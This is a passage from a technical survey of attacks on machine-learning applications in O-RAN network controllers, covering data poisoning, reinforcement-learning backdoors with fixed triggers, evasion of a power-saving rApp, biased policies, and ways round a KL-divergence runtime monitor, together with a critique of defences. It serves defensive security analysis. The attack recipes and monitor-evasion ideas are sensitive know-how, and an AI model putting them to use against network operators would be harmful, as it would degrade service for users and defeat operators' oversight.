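The faster method is much easier to poison but recovers almost at once. Making a model adapt quickly to changing traffic therefore also lets an attacker change it quickly. The attacker in this example needs no access to the model and only has to know that low load figures produce low forecasts.

### From a false report to a new model

The load reports that base stations send over O1 pass through the data lake, the data host and the feature store before the training host uses them. An attacker can corrupt this data at several points, for example by sending false reports from a compromised base station or by altering a database that still has its default password. Gajjar and colleagues also describe a malicious rApp that is installed to clean and combine measurements for other applications. It doesn't need a misconfiguration to alter the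 data, because the operator has already given it permission to do so.

One false value can affect several training examples. If a model forecasts the next load from the past 12 values, each value is an input in 12 examples and the target in a 13th. The attacker therefore corrupts both inputs and targets without changing any separate labels.

Operators test a new model before deploying it, but often on records held back from the dataset used to train it. If some of those records are also false, a model that has learned the false pattern will predict them well, and might even score better than one that hasn't. Good test results are therefore weak evidence that the training data weren't poisoned, unless the test data come from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

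### Feedback that confirms the mistake

The non-real-time controller monitors network performance and refines its policies accordingly. Riggio argues that a malicious rApp could exploit this by misreporting performance or biasing the training data. The platform's own models would then produce steadily worse policies, although no single policy would look malicious.

The forecasting example shows how such a loop could sustain itself. After four false days, the faster method forecasts 18.2% and the rApp puts the cell to sleep. If the attack then stops and the rApp receives the true demand, it corrects itself the next day. But a sleeping cell carries no traffic. If the operator records this as a load of zero, the next two forecasts are 12.7% and 8.9%, and the cell never wakes up. An rApp that used the load of the whole area would avoid this, because the displaced users would appear in neighbouring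 cells.

Riggio goes further and says his scenario of a compromised slice-management rApp demonstrates such self-reinforcing harm, which would persist after the operator removed the malicious policy. He uses this claim to dispute a security report for the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) that rates the risk from rApps as medium. However, the scenario is hypothetical and describes an rApp that issues biased policies, not a platform model that learns from them. The mechanism is plausible, but he neither explains it in detail nor measures it.

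### Backdoors in purchased models

Ordinary poisoning makes a model worse, so an operator may notice it in testing. A backdoored model performs well until it receives its trigger. According to Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker has two aims: the agent should learn its intended task, and it should also behave as the attacker chooses when it sees a fixed trigger. If π is the normal policy, π′ the backdoored one, *s* the network's state and *t* the attacker's chosen action, the aims are:

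*Without the trigger: π′(s) = π(s)*

*With the trigger: π′(s + trigger) = t*

Reinforcement learning gives an attacker an additional target, the reward that tells the agent how good an action was. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, adapted four existing attacks to O-RAN:

| Attack | What the attacker does during training |
|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Inserts the trigger and raises the reward for the harmful action |
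| SleeperNets | Changes stored rewards after each episode, when its outcome is known |
| BadRL | Poisons only the steps at which the choice of action matters most |
| Q-Incept | Inserts invented experiences into the stored training records |

In TrojDRL, when the trigger is present, the attacker adds a bonus *b* to the reward if the agent takes the harmful action and subtracts *b* if it takes the other action. Without the trigger, the harmful action carries a penalty. The agent learns to take the harmful action only when the trigger is present, because doing so earns it more reward.

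Lacava and colleagues tested backdoors on an emulated network. They used 73 hours of recorded measurements from seven base stations to train an xApp that divides 50 resource blocks among three slices. The xApp's agent could choose from 21 allocations. The attacker wanted the broadband slice, which had the highest demand, to receive the minimum of 3 blocks whenever the trigger appeared.

SleeperNets succeeded in up to about 90% of cases, but TrojDRL never reached 5%. When the poisoned xApps ran on a live controller in the emulator, average user throughput fell by 87%. This loss depends heavily on which allocations the xApp is allowed to choose. If throughput is proportional to the number of blocks, a cut from 23 blocks to 3 would reduce it by 87%.

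Lacava and colleagues considered two triggers. The first sets three measurements to −1, −2 and −3, impossible values that a simple check would reject. The second sets the number of connected devices to 19 and the power headroom, a device's report of its spare transmission power, to 15. They consider the second trigger harder to detect because its values lie within the normal range, but a check for unfamiliar values could have caught it, since neither value occurs in their dataset, where the headroom is always 0 or 31.

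With a trigger like the second one, an attacker with enough modified phones might set off the backdoor without any access to the controller or its interfaces, because phones determine how many devices connect to a cell and report their own headroom. The researchers didn't test this because they assume that the attacker tampers with data on E2 or in the shared data layer.

Uddin and colleagues used only recorded data, with 8 measurements over 20 time steps and an agent that chose between a normal and a harmful action. The TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept attacks succeeded every time with a trigger that lowers the bitrate and coding scheme and raises the error rate. TrojDRL may have done much better than in Lacava and colleagues' study because Uddin and colleagues poisoned half of the training episodes and their agent had only two actions. Lacava and colleagues poisoned at most 25% of observations.

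The reported loss in this study needs care. The agent's total reward fell from about 0.17 to between −3.8 and −4.7, depending on the attack, but the researchers set a fixed penalty for each harmful action. Their tests with different penalties show how much this matters:

| Penalty per harmful action | Total reward under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.06 | −2.54 |
| 0.12 | −4.91 |

An episode has 50 steps, and each step counts 1% less than the previous one. A penalty of 0.12 therefore adds up as follows:

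*0.12 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 4.74*

The penalty accounts for almost all of the drop in reward from −0.16 to −4.91. The experiment shows that the triggers work, but an operator can learn little from that drop about what users would experience.

### Who could plant a backdoor?

Backdoor attacks differ in the access they assume. Vyas, Caron and colleagues, in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, criticise earlier work on reinforcement learning for considering only training-time attacks by someone with full access. Rathbun and colleagues criticise the assumption that an attacker can set rewards to any value, even far outside the natural range, and note that attacks that rely on this fail once the rewards are constrained.

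Both assumptions are reasonable for a supplier who trains the model and sells the finished product, but much less reasonable for an intruder who can only insert false measurements into the operator's data lake. Lacava and colleagues distinguish the same two attackers and test only the supplier. They consider an attacker with access only to data very unlikely in O-RAN, because models must learn offline before deployment and online training is limited to fine-tuning.

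Offline training prevents an attacker from influencing a model while it explores the live network, but the attacker can still falsify the recorded data, which come from that network. If the operator computes rewards from measurements, false measurements also produce false rewards. The attack is difficult mainly because the attacker must insert the right records before the operator collects the dataset, and then wait for a model that they can't inspect.

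Uddin and colleagues mix the two kinds of attacker. They describe a malicious vendor who publishes a backdoored model, but assume that the attacker manipulates only observations, rewards and stored records, a limit that a vendor has no reason to accept.

Both experiments concern xApps. A supplier could ship a backdoored rApp in the same way, using a certain sequence of load figures as the trigger, but neither study tested whether this would work on the slower, more aggregated data that an rApp receives.

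### Shared training across sites

In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which combines them. Kirana and colleagues include it among the methods in their survey of machine learning in O-RAN. It suits operators who don't want to move large amounts of telemetry or can't share it. For *n* sites with equal influence, the server calculates:

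*New weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n*

Each Δ is the change that one site proposes to the shared model. A malicious site can poison the model directly by inventing its Δ, without falsifying any measurements. The server can't look for false load figures because it never sees the data.

Averaging limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an attacker controls one of 20 sites and tries to lower a weight by 0.3. If the other sites send no change, the attacker must send −6, which would stand out if honest changes are usually around 0.1. The attacker could instead send −0.6 in each of ten rounds. The honest sites would probably push the weight back up between rounds, so the attacker would need more rounds or larger changes. How well this works in a RAN also depends on how much honest sites differ, because a city centre and a village may send very different changes without any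 attack. None of the O-RAN experiments discussed here used federated training.

### What a model reveals about its training data

Membership inference works because models often fit the records they learned from better than new ones. The attacker runs a record through the model, measures the loss, and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold:

*Guess "member" if L(θ, record) < τ*

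A flag from this attack can be weak evidence that any single person's device was in the training set. Suppose the attack flags 60% of the devices in the training set and 40% of the others. If only 1% of the devices the attacker checks were in the training set, about 1.5% of the flagged devices were in it. The attack is more useful to someone who already suspects that a certain phone was in a certain area.

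In data reconstruction, the attacker starts from an arbitrary input and adjusts it until the model responds as it would to a training record. Riggio notes that someone who can query an rApp's model could do this through ordinary, permitted requests. The information recovered would depend on the model. A power-saving model is trained on the load of whole cells, so the attacker might recover only a typical weekday load curve. A model that predicts the service quality of individual devices could reveal much more.

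An attacker with read access to the telemetry has little need for either attack, because they can copy the records directly.

These attacks therefore matter most when a model is shared with parties who don't have its training data. Riggio expects marketplaces in which a vendor develops an rApp once and deploys it at several operators, possibly in different countries. If the vendor trains the model on one operator's records, a second operator could query its copy without limit to look for information about the first operator's customers. Pooling data adds to the risk, because a model trained on data from a whole city has learned from more people than one trained on data from a single cell. However, these are potential risks rather than measured leaks from an O-RAN model.

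### The power-saving experiment

The main experiment on an rApp tests evasion. Gajjar and colleagues trained a power-saving model on 40 days of load data from a real city-scale network. Each sector in the study had one coverage cell, which serves a wide area, and two capacity cells, which handle additional traffic. The model looked at the load of these cells and their neighbours and chose one of six actions:

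- switch on the first capacity cell, the second, or both
- switch off the first capacity cell, the second, or both

The attacker added a universal perturbation to the load figures. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of targeted and untargeted attacks. "Best other" is the most successful of the four surrogates whose design differed from the target's.

| ε | Targeted, same design | Targeted, MobileNet | Targeted, best other | Untargeted, same design | Untargeted, MobileNet | Untargeted, best other |
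|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| 0.2 | 41.2 | 11.4 | 37.6 | 66.4 | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.3 | 52.4 | 20.9 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 49.8 | 69.7 |
| 0.5 | 78.6 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 95.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

At ε = 0.5, a black-box attacker could force an action of their choice 68.8% of the time and cause some error 90.0% of the time. These rates drop sharply at smaller ε, and they hold only if the attacker picked the right surrogate model. An attacker who had chosen MobileNet, the best surrogate at ε = 0.5, would have succeeded in only 20.9% of targeted attacks at ε = 0.3.

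A larger perturbation budget (ε) didn't always make targeted attacks more successful. With DenseNet, targeted success went from 1.7% at ε = 0.1 to 0% at ε = 0.2, then rose to 44.6% and fell again to 32.4%. Gajjar and colleagues attribute the first drop to clipping, which limits altered values to the permitted range. Untargeted success rose over the same step, so the perturbation was still causing errors, but not the intended one.

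The rates for untargeted attacks overstate the danger to users because three of the six actions switch cells on. Switching a cell on unnecessarily wastes electricity but doesn't reduce service. The paper doesn't report how many errors switched off a cell that users needed.

They also don't report the load at which the attacks succeeded. A small change most easily reverses a decision that was already close, and close decisions probably occur in cells with little traffic. Most of the successful attacks at ε = 0.1, where the success rate was 14.6%, might therefore have been harmless. But that rate would be alarming if it also applied to busy sectors, because an attacker who targeted 250 of them at once could expect to force the chosen action in about 36.

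The larger budgets allow changes that are hard to call subtle. If load is scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 lets the attacker report a load of 80% as 30%. As with the interference classifier, an attacker who can make changes this large could instead replay old data, such as the load figures from 3 a.m. The researchers didn't test whether replaying old data would work as well.

### Two cells switched off at peak

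Gajjar and colleagues then measured the effect on service in a commercial emulator, which simulated a base station with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. Each coverage cell had ten connected devices, and the number in the capacity cells varied from 0 to 55. The rApp collected load data and sent its decisions over O1.

The attacker caused the rApp to switch off two of the six capacity cells at peak load. Their users moved to the overlapping coverage cells, which already had users of their own, and downlink throughput dropped suddenly. The researchers show the drop in a graph but don't report its size or duration. The experiment therefore confirms that false load figures can lead the rApp to take a wrong action that slows service for users. An operator could learn little about its own network from the size of the drop anyway, because the researchers chose the emulated users and traffic.

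### How many sectors fit into 15 minutes?

The researchers also tried tailored changes, using projected gradient descent with DenseNet as the surrogate. These forced the chosen action more often than the universal perturbation did, but altered the inputs more and took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs:

*29.75 × 60 / 500 = 3.57 seconds per input*

*15 × 60 / 3.57 ≈ 252 inputs per 15-minute interval*

Preparing one input takes 3.57 seconds, which would be too slow for even a single decision on the near-real-time controller. On the non-real-time controller, one computer can prepare about 250 inputs before the next load figures arrive. Each input leads to a decision about one sector, so one computer can cover about 250 sectors with 500 capacity cells.

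Gajjar and colleagues argue that the method would be impractical against thousands of cells. They are right that universal perturbations scale better, but this scaling limit seems easy to get around. The attacker could use four computers to cover 1,000 sectors, or attack only the busiest ones.

The timing of the rApp's data read is a more serious problem for the attacker. If the rApp reads the data ten seconds after the newest load figures arrive, the attacker has time to tailor only two or three inputs. The attacker could prepare more in advance by predicting the newest figures, because the other 11 of the 12 time steps in each input would already be known and load rarely changes much in 15 minutes. The researchers didn't test such predictions, so 250 is an upper estimate for one computer.

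### How a bad policy reaches the xApps

An rApp can also harm the network through the policies it sends to the near-real-time controller. Riggio traces the path in the O-RAN Software Community's reference platform:

1. The rApp submits a policy to the platform's policy service, for example to change a slice's guaranteed bit rate.
2. The service checks that all required fields are present and that each value lies within its permitted range.
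3. The platform sends the policy over A1 to the near-real-time controller.
4. The xApps that subscribe to such policies follow it.

A policy that cuts a slice's guaranteed bit rate by 25% passes these checks if the new value is still within the range. The service doesn't compare the policy with the rApp's earlier policies or with network conditions. It also handles new policies and changes to existing ones the same way, which makes changes harder to audit. The near-real-time controller and its xApps rely on the platform to check the policy.

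An attacker who can write policies, like one who can send control instructions over E2, does not need to deceive a model. Besides policies that slowly shift resources, Riggio mentions contradictory policies, floods of useless ones, and policies that make the control loops oscillate.

His two detailed scenarios, the slice-management rApp with hidden code and the energy-saving rApp with excessive permissions, are based on analysis rather than measurement. In the second, the intruder could also go beyond copying data, because container platforms may by default give each application a credential for the platform's own controls. If the operator hasn't restricted this credential or separated the rApps' network traffic, an intruder in one rApp could reach data meant for others. This matters for poisoning as well, because an intruder could use a low-value rApp to reach one that prepares training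 data.

### Can an operator see a biased policy?

Riggio did measure how visible biased policies are. He ran a normal and a malicious rApp on the reference platform, with emulated traffic. The malicious one shifted its policies' service parameters by up to 20% of their range. He then compared the two streams of policies using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

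*D = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x) / q(x))*

Here *p* is the distribution of values in the suspicious policies and *q* the distribution in normal ones. *D* is 0 if the two distributions are identical. The alarm threshold was 0.10, a level that normal policies exceeded less than 1% of the time.

| Bias | *D* over 50 policies | *D* over 200 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
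| 15% or more | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

A 5% bias went undetected in both cases. Riggio also writes that a bias below about 12% is undetectable no matter how many policies the operator compares. His own results contradict this, since a 10% bias over 200 policies gave a value three times the alarm level.

The time needed to collect 200 policies depends on how often the rApp issues them. At one per second, as in the experiment, it takes 3.3 minutes. At one every 15 minutes it takes 50 hours, so a slow rApp could do harm for two days before the operator had enough data. The experiment doesn't show how much harm, because Riggio measured the policies and not their effect on users. Users might not notice the effect of a 5% bias that nobody can detect.

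### Attack families by controller

The next table compares the evidence for the two controllers. "Demonstrated" means researchers carried out the attack on an application for that controller, even if only in a laboratory, in an emulator or on recorded data. "Argued" means a source explains how the attack would work there but doesn't test it. "Untested" means the sources discussed so far do neither for that controller. None of the experiments in these sources attacked an rApp built on a language model.

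| Family | Near-real-time controller | Non-real-time controller |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Demonstrated: interference classification | Demonstrated: power saving |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Argued: false training data in the shared data layer | Argued: false telemetry and feedback |
| Poisoning of federated training | Untested | Untested |
| Backdoor | Demonstrated: slicing xApp in an emulator | Untested |
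| Model extraction | Demonstrated: interference classification | Demonstrated: power saving |
| Membership inference | Argued: traffic steering | Untested |
| Data reconstruction | Argued: service quality prediction | Argued: queries to an rApp's model |
| Resource exhaustion | Argued: slow inputs, floods of requests | Untested |
| Harmful instructions without deceiving a model | Demonstrated: signed xApps misusing E2 | Argued: biased policies over A1; only their visibility measured |

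## Defences and the attackers they assume

A defence that stops one attacker may be useless against another with different knowledge or access. A claim that a defence works must therefore describe the attacker in the same detail as a threat model. The defences below either change the model to make it harder to fool or limit who can reach its data.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. It relies on the last step of a classifier, called softmax, which turns the model's raw scores *z* into probabilities:

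*P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*

*T* is the temperature. If a model's scores for two answers differ by 4, the higher-scoring answer gets a probability of 98.2% at *T* = 1 but 59.9% at *T* = 10. The same answer still ranks first, but the softer probabilities contain more information about how close the decision was.

Chiejina and colleagues used distillation to protect their interference classifier:

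1. They trained a "teacher" model at a high temperature.
2. They ran the training inputs through the teacher to get its soft probabilities.
3. They trained a "student" with the same architecture to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities.
4. They installed the student in the xApp.

The student's training gave most weight to the teacher:

*Loss = 0.1 × error on the correct answers + 0.9 × difference from the teacher's probabilities*

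Distillation is meant to deprive the attacker of useful gradients. In the original form of the defence, the student also trains at a high temperature but runs at *T* = 1, which pushes its raw scores far apart. When the scores are 4 apart, the gradient that an untargeted attack follows is proportional to 1 − 0.982, or about 0.02. When they are 40 apart, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which a computer will often round to zero, leaving the fast gradient sign method without a direction for its perturbation.

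The boundary between a model's answers remains when its gradients are masked, and an attacker may find it in another way. Habler and colleagues warned in 2022 that models with masked gradients often remain vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the model altered inputs during training and teaches it to answer them correctly. In the notation used for evasion, the aim is to find the weights θ that give the lowest loss under the worst permitted change:

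*Minimise over θ: the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

In practice, developers approximate the worst change with a known attack:

1. They run the attack on the training inputs.
2. They label each altered input with the correct answer for the original.
3. They train the model on the original and altered inputs together.

The small classifier from the section on the near-real-time controller shows the drawback. It reports interference if 3*b* − 2*s* is above 0, and an attacker with ε = 0.06 can lower this score by 0.3. If training moved the threshold from 0 to −0.3, this attacker could no longer hide any interference that the classifier used to detect. But a clean signal with a score of −0.15 would now cause a false alarm, and an attacker could cause false alarms with smaller changes than before.

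The defence also depends on the attack that the developers choose. A model trained only on small changes may still fail on larger ones.

### The 2024 study: distillation works

Chiejina and colleagues tested distillation and adversarial training against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and a perturbation budget of up to ε = 0.1. At that budget, distillation raised the spectrogram classifier's accuracy from 0% to 96% and the measurement classifier's from 3.7% to 98.3%. Throughput on the testbed returned to roughly what it was without an attack. Adversarial training helped the measurement classifier somewhat but barely helped the spectrogram classifier.

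The 98.3% is slightly higher than the undefended classifier's accuracy without any attack, so the attack seems to have had no effect. Vanishing gradients could explain this, although the researchers give the student's training temperature as 1, which wouldn't push its scores apart as described above. They may instead have reused input changes computed for the undefended model. They don't say whether they recomputed the attack on the student, as an attacker with full knowledge would.

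The comparison also put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the model was trained only on changes of ε = 0.02 and then tested on changes up to five times as large.

### The 2025 retest: distillation hardly matters

Gajjar and colleagues tested the same two defences on the spectrogram classifier against their black-box attacker, who clones the defended model by watching its inputs and decisions. For adversarial training, they added seven altered versions of each of the 1,500 training samples, with ε between 0.02 and 0.5, which brought the training set to 12,000 samples.

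The attacker had to increase the average perturbation distance, the average size of the changes to the inputs, by about 0.05 against distillation and about 0.16 against adversarial training. Both defences made the attack harder, but neither prevented it.

The researchers describe a distance of 0.35 as the "hard boundary" for the defence. If the attack overcame adversarial training at that distance, the undefended classifier failed at about 0.19 and the distilled one at about 0.24. Distillation would then have increased the distance the attack needed by about a quarter, and adversarial training by more than four fifths. These are rough estimates. Their main results with the same kind of surrogate suggest that the undefended classifier fails at about 0.14 under universal changes and 0.25 under tailored ones, so it is unclear which attack they used in the retest.

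The results for the power-saving rApp were similar. Adversarial training generally reduced the success of targeted attacks more than distillation did, although distillation did better at small ε. But the researchers generated the altered training examples with DenseNet, the same surrogate architecture the attacker used. They call this realistic, but an operator can't know which surrogate an attacker will choose, so adversarial training might do worse in practice.

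### Why the verdict changed

Gajjar and colleagues believe that distillation failed because the attacker's clone copied the defended model's decision boundary. This makes sense because cloning requires only the model's decisions, which distillation must preserve for the xApp to work. The attacker trains an ordinary network on those decisions, and this network has usable gradients even if the original doesn't. Habler and colleagues had likewise credited adversarial training, but not distillation, with protecting models against attacks prepared on a surrogate.

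The paper doesn't test this explanation. One test would be to clone the undefended classifier and use that clone to attack the distilled one. If the attack worked just as well, its success would not depend on copying the defended boundary.

The budgets also differed, with the 2024 study stopping at ε = 0.1. At that budget, even the undefended classifier kept an accuracy of 87.2% against tailored changes and 98.8% against universal ones when the 2025 attacker used a DenseNet surrogate. This attacker would therefore have failed the 2024 test without any defence. The retest shows that distillation doesn't stop a black-box attacker who can make large changes, but it doesn't show that the 2024 figures were wrong for small ones.

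Adversarial training probably overtook distillation partly because a second team trained the model on much larger input perturbations. An operator comparing the two defences should therefore consider the size of the perturbations used in training as well as the method.

The attacker in the retest adapted to the defences without knowing about them, because the clone learned from the defended model's behaviour. The retest doesn't cover an attacker who knows that the operator trained against DenseNet and could therefore switch to another surrogate or combine several.

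Neither defence can stop a replay attack, because the model correctly classifies an old clean spectrogram as clean. Checks on the age and consistency of the data would help more. They could also make adversarial training more useful, because it forces attackers to make larger changes, which the checks are more likely to detect.

### The energy cost of resisting poisoning

Losada and colleagues measured the energy used by Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoning. It divides the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function, which always turns the same record into the same number, assigns each record to one part, so a poisoned record can influence only one model. With 15 models, an attacker would have to corrupt at least eight to overturn a unanimous vote.

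The researchers tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, not on network data. They used the image recognition network ResNet-32 and poisoned between 5% and 40% of the data. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed at around 80%. The poisoning caused the models to misclassify less than 1% of targeted images at poisoning rates up to 15%, but 28% at a rate of 40%.

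These poisoning rates are far above those the voting argument covers. Even 5% of a single class would be 250 training images, enough to reach all 15 models. The low error rates at moderate poisoning are therefore an experimental result for this attack and might not hold for another.

The researchers measured energy use on a desktop computer with 15 parts and with 500, at a poisoning rate of 5%. With 500 parts, the defence used over 200 watt-hours more, an increase of more than 10%, and accuracy fell to about 50%. The poisoning rate had no clear effect on energy use, as one would expect, because the defence processes false and honest records in the same way.

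The comparison shows how much energy is added by using more parts. Working out how much the defence adds overall would require a measurement with a single undefended model. The increase from using more parts is small: an operator who retrained one model every day would use about 73 kilowatt-hours more per year with 500 parts than with 15. Training energy probably rose so little because each record still trains only one model, however many parts there are. But when the models are run, every new input has to go through all of them.

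This defence would need some care with telemetry. In the load forecasting example from the previous section, one false value appears in 13 training examples. A hash function that assigned these to 15 parts at random would put them in about nine on average, which is a majority. The operator could avoid this by assigning all the data from one cell to the same part. An attacker who controlled one base station could then corrupt only the models trained on its cells.

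### What the near-real-time deadline allows

Losada and colleagues say that few mitigation methods are fast enough for O-RAN's time limits, but they didn't measure timing. Chiejina and colleagues' figures give some idea of what would fit within those limits. The next table assumes that each model in a vote takes the same time as their classifier and that the models run one after another.

| Number of models voting | Loop time, spectrograms | Loop time, measurements |
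|---|---|---|
| 1 | 546 ms | 56 ms |
| 11 | 986 ms | 79 ms |
| 15 | 1,162 ms | 89 ms |
| 500 | 22.5 s | 1.2 s |

A vote among 15 models would exceed the 1-second limit when the inputs are spectrograms but finish well within it when they are measurements. An operator could run the models in parallel, but this would require more hardware.

Gajjar and colleagues chose to test distillation and adversarial training because neither adds computation when the model runs. Habler and colleagues list defences that do slow inference, including voting models, detectors (extra models that look for manipulated inputs) and feature squeezing. Feature squeezing simplifies the input, for example by rounding its values, so that small changes disappear. It can also noticeably reduce accuracy.

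A slow detector could still run alongside the xApp and raise an alarm after the decision. This wouldn't prevent the first wrong action, but it might stop an attack that has to continue for minutes to do much harm.

Training-time defences can use the non-real-time controller, where the deadline doesn't apply. One example is data sanitisation, which removes training records with a suspiciously large influence on the model. In a study cited by Habler and colleagues, it improved robustness by 10% and reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%, but made training five times longer. The longer training would be acceptable for a model the operator retrains weekly, but less so for one that learns continuously.

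### Matching access controls to adversaries

Limiting access can help even if nobody knows how to make the model robust. An rApp that can't write load figures can't use them for evasion, no matter what surrogate model its developer has trained.

Riggio argues that his five adversaries need different controls. He proposes package certification and runtime monitoring against the malicious vendor and the compromised build pipeline. For the over-privileged rApp he recommends least privilege, giving each application only the access it needs. He proposes container isolation to counter an intruder in the execution environment, and strict checks on every request to counter one in the management plane.

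He also rates how well each control covers each threat. To get "full coverage", a control must address the root cause and need no additional controls. By this standard, some of his ratings are too generous. Runtime monitoring gets full coverage against malicious packages, policy manipulation and data theft, but this assumes that the operator has first recorded a period of clean behaviour. The rating for data theft also contradicts his argument that monitoring can't identify an over-privileged rApp.

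### Vetting packages

Vetting goes beyond checking the vendor's signature. Riggio proposes that testers analyse the code, look for libraries with known flaws, and run the application in a sandbox (an isolated environment). This would catch careless vendors and some malicious ones, but it would be less effective against dormant code unless the sandbox happened to reproduce the trigger.

Vetting code also reveals little about a model's weights. A backdoored model can run on flawless code because the backdoor is in the weights, which look much like any others. Tests on ordinary data won't reveal the backdoor either.

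Riggio suggests full certification for rApps that can write policies and lighter checks for those that only read data, to reduce delays for vendors. This division makes sense for attacks that disrupt service, but his example of data theft involves an rApp that needed only read access. An rApp that reads telemetry from a whole city deserves a thorough check even if it can't change anything.

### Least privilege and the case monitoring can't catch

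Monitoring can't reliably catch an over-privileged rApp, because the operator has authorised its access. The operator therefore has to remove unneeded permissions before the rApp starts work. Riggio recommends giving each running copy of an rApp its own identity and checking every request against a list of the data types and network areas it may use. He also recommends reviewing permissions at least every three months and after the rApp changes.

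Monitoring might still catch an intruder who takes over such an rApp and, as in his scenario, forwards handover records to an outside server. The operator could also block the rApp from contacting any outside address it doesn't need. But this wouldn't help if the rApp had a legitimate connection to its vendor, or if it misused the records without sending them anywhere.

Riggio estimates that checking each request adds 2 to 10 milliseconds, which hardly matters to an rApp that acts once a minute. If checks on the near-real-time controller took as long, an xApp that accessed the database three times per loop would spend 6 to 30 milliseconds per loop on them. The measurement classifier's 56-millisecond loop has room for this delay, but a 10-millisecond loop would not. The controller could instead check an xApp's permissions when the xApp connects and reuse the result for a short time, but it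 would then react more slowly when the operator withdraws a permission.

Least privilege can't remove access that an application needs, such as the monitoring xApp's permission to write measurements.

### Runtime monitoring

Monitoring is more useful against applications whose behaviour changes. Riggio suggests tracking each rApp's requests, the policies it issues, and its use of processing power, memory and the network. A new rApp would run under observation for a trial period before it gained full rights. Malicious code that stayed inactive until after the trial would pass it, but its later behaviour would differ from the recorded baseline.

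The amount of data is manageable. Riggio writes that an rApp issuing one policy per second produces about 864,000 records a day, but a day has only 86,400 seconds. His figure fits ten rApps for one day, or one rApp for ten days.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. The alarm is set to go off for just under 1% of normal windows. If each window contains 200 policies and the rApp issues one per second, there are 432 windows a day, so the operator could get about four false alarms a day per rApp, or around 40 with ten rApps. Engineers who receive that many may begin to ignore them, but a higher threshold would let more manipulation pass.

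An attacker who knows how the detector works has an easier way to avoid it. The detector examines five policy settings separately and averages the results. Suppose the rApp normally gives a high guaranteed bit rate to high-priority slices. A malicious version could give the high rates to low-priority slices instead, while issuing each value as often as before. The distribution of each setting would stay the same, so the detector wouldn't flag the change. Riggio acknowledges this weakness but didn't test an attack that exploits it. He explains that checking combinations of settings would require more data than his windows contain.

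Gajjar and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for the shared data layer and for running xApps, but leave it to future work.

### Isolation and authenticated interfaces

Container isolation limits what an intruder can reach from one compromised application. Riggio recommends that the operating system allow each container only the functions it needs, that applications be unable to contact each other unless the operator permits it, and that they share as little storage as possible. He expects these restrictions to have little effect on speed. The main work is finding out which applications need to communicate, because blocking a necessary connection could disrupt the service.

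Isolation can contain an intruder who has broken into one rApp, but it doesn't limit what the intruder can do through that rApp's own permissions. It also depends on the software and hardware that enforce it, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier of the container platform.

Authenticated interfaces stop interceptors and let the operator trace requests to a particular application, which is necessary for enforcing individual permissions. But an intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials would also pass these checks, and may be able to change the permissions. Riggio also warns that legitimate connections will stop working if the operator fails to renew certificates in time.

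### Which attackers remain

The next table pairs these defences with the actors introduced earlier. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above, since no experiment has tested all the defences together.

| Actor | Most useful defences | What the actor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor on an interface | Authenticated, encrypted connections | Block traffic |
| Malicious vendor or compromised build pipeline | Vetting, least privilege, monitoring | Hide dormant code or a backdoor; misuse the access the application needs |
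| Over-privileged rApp, or an intruder who takes it over | Least privilege, limits on outside connections | Misuse the data the rApp needs |
| xApp that must write measurements | Adversarial training, checks on the age and consistency of data | Write plausible false values |
| Intruder in one application's container | Isolation, least privilege | Anything that application may do |
| Supplier of the controller platform, container software or hardware | Careful choice of supplier | Almost anything, because the other controls run on its products |
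| Data provider | Data sanitisation, voting models, separate test data | Poison slowly or across many sources |
| Model provider | Tests on the operator's own data | Deliver a model with a hidden trigger |
| Intruder with administrative access | Strict checks on every request, separate approval of changes to permissions | Misuse the rights of the stolen account |
| Compromised base station | Comparison with neighbouring cells | Report plausible false loads |
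| Phone | Adversarial training, consistency checks | Send plausible false measurements |
| Y1 consumer working with a jammer | Less detailed analytics | Jam without the analytics |
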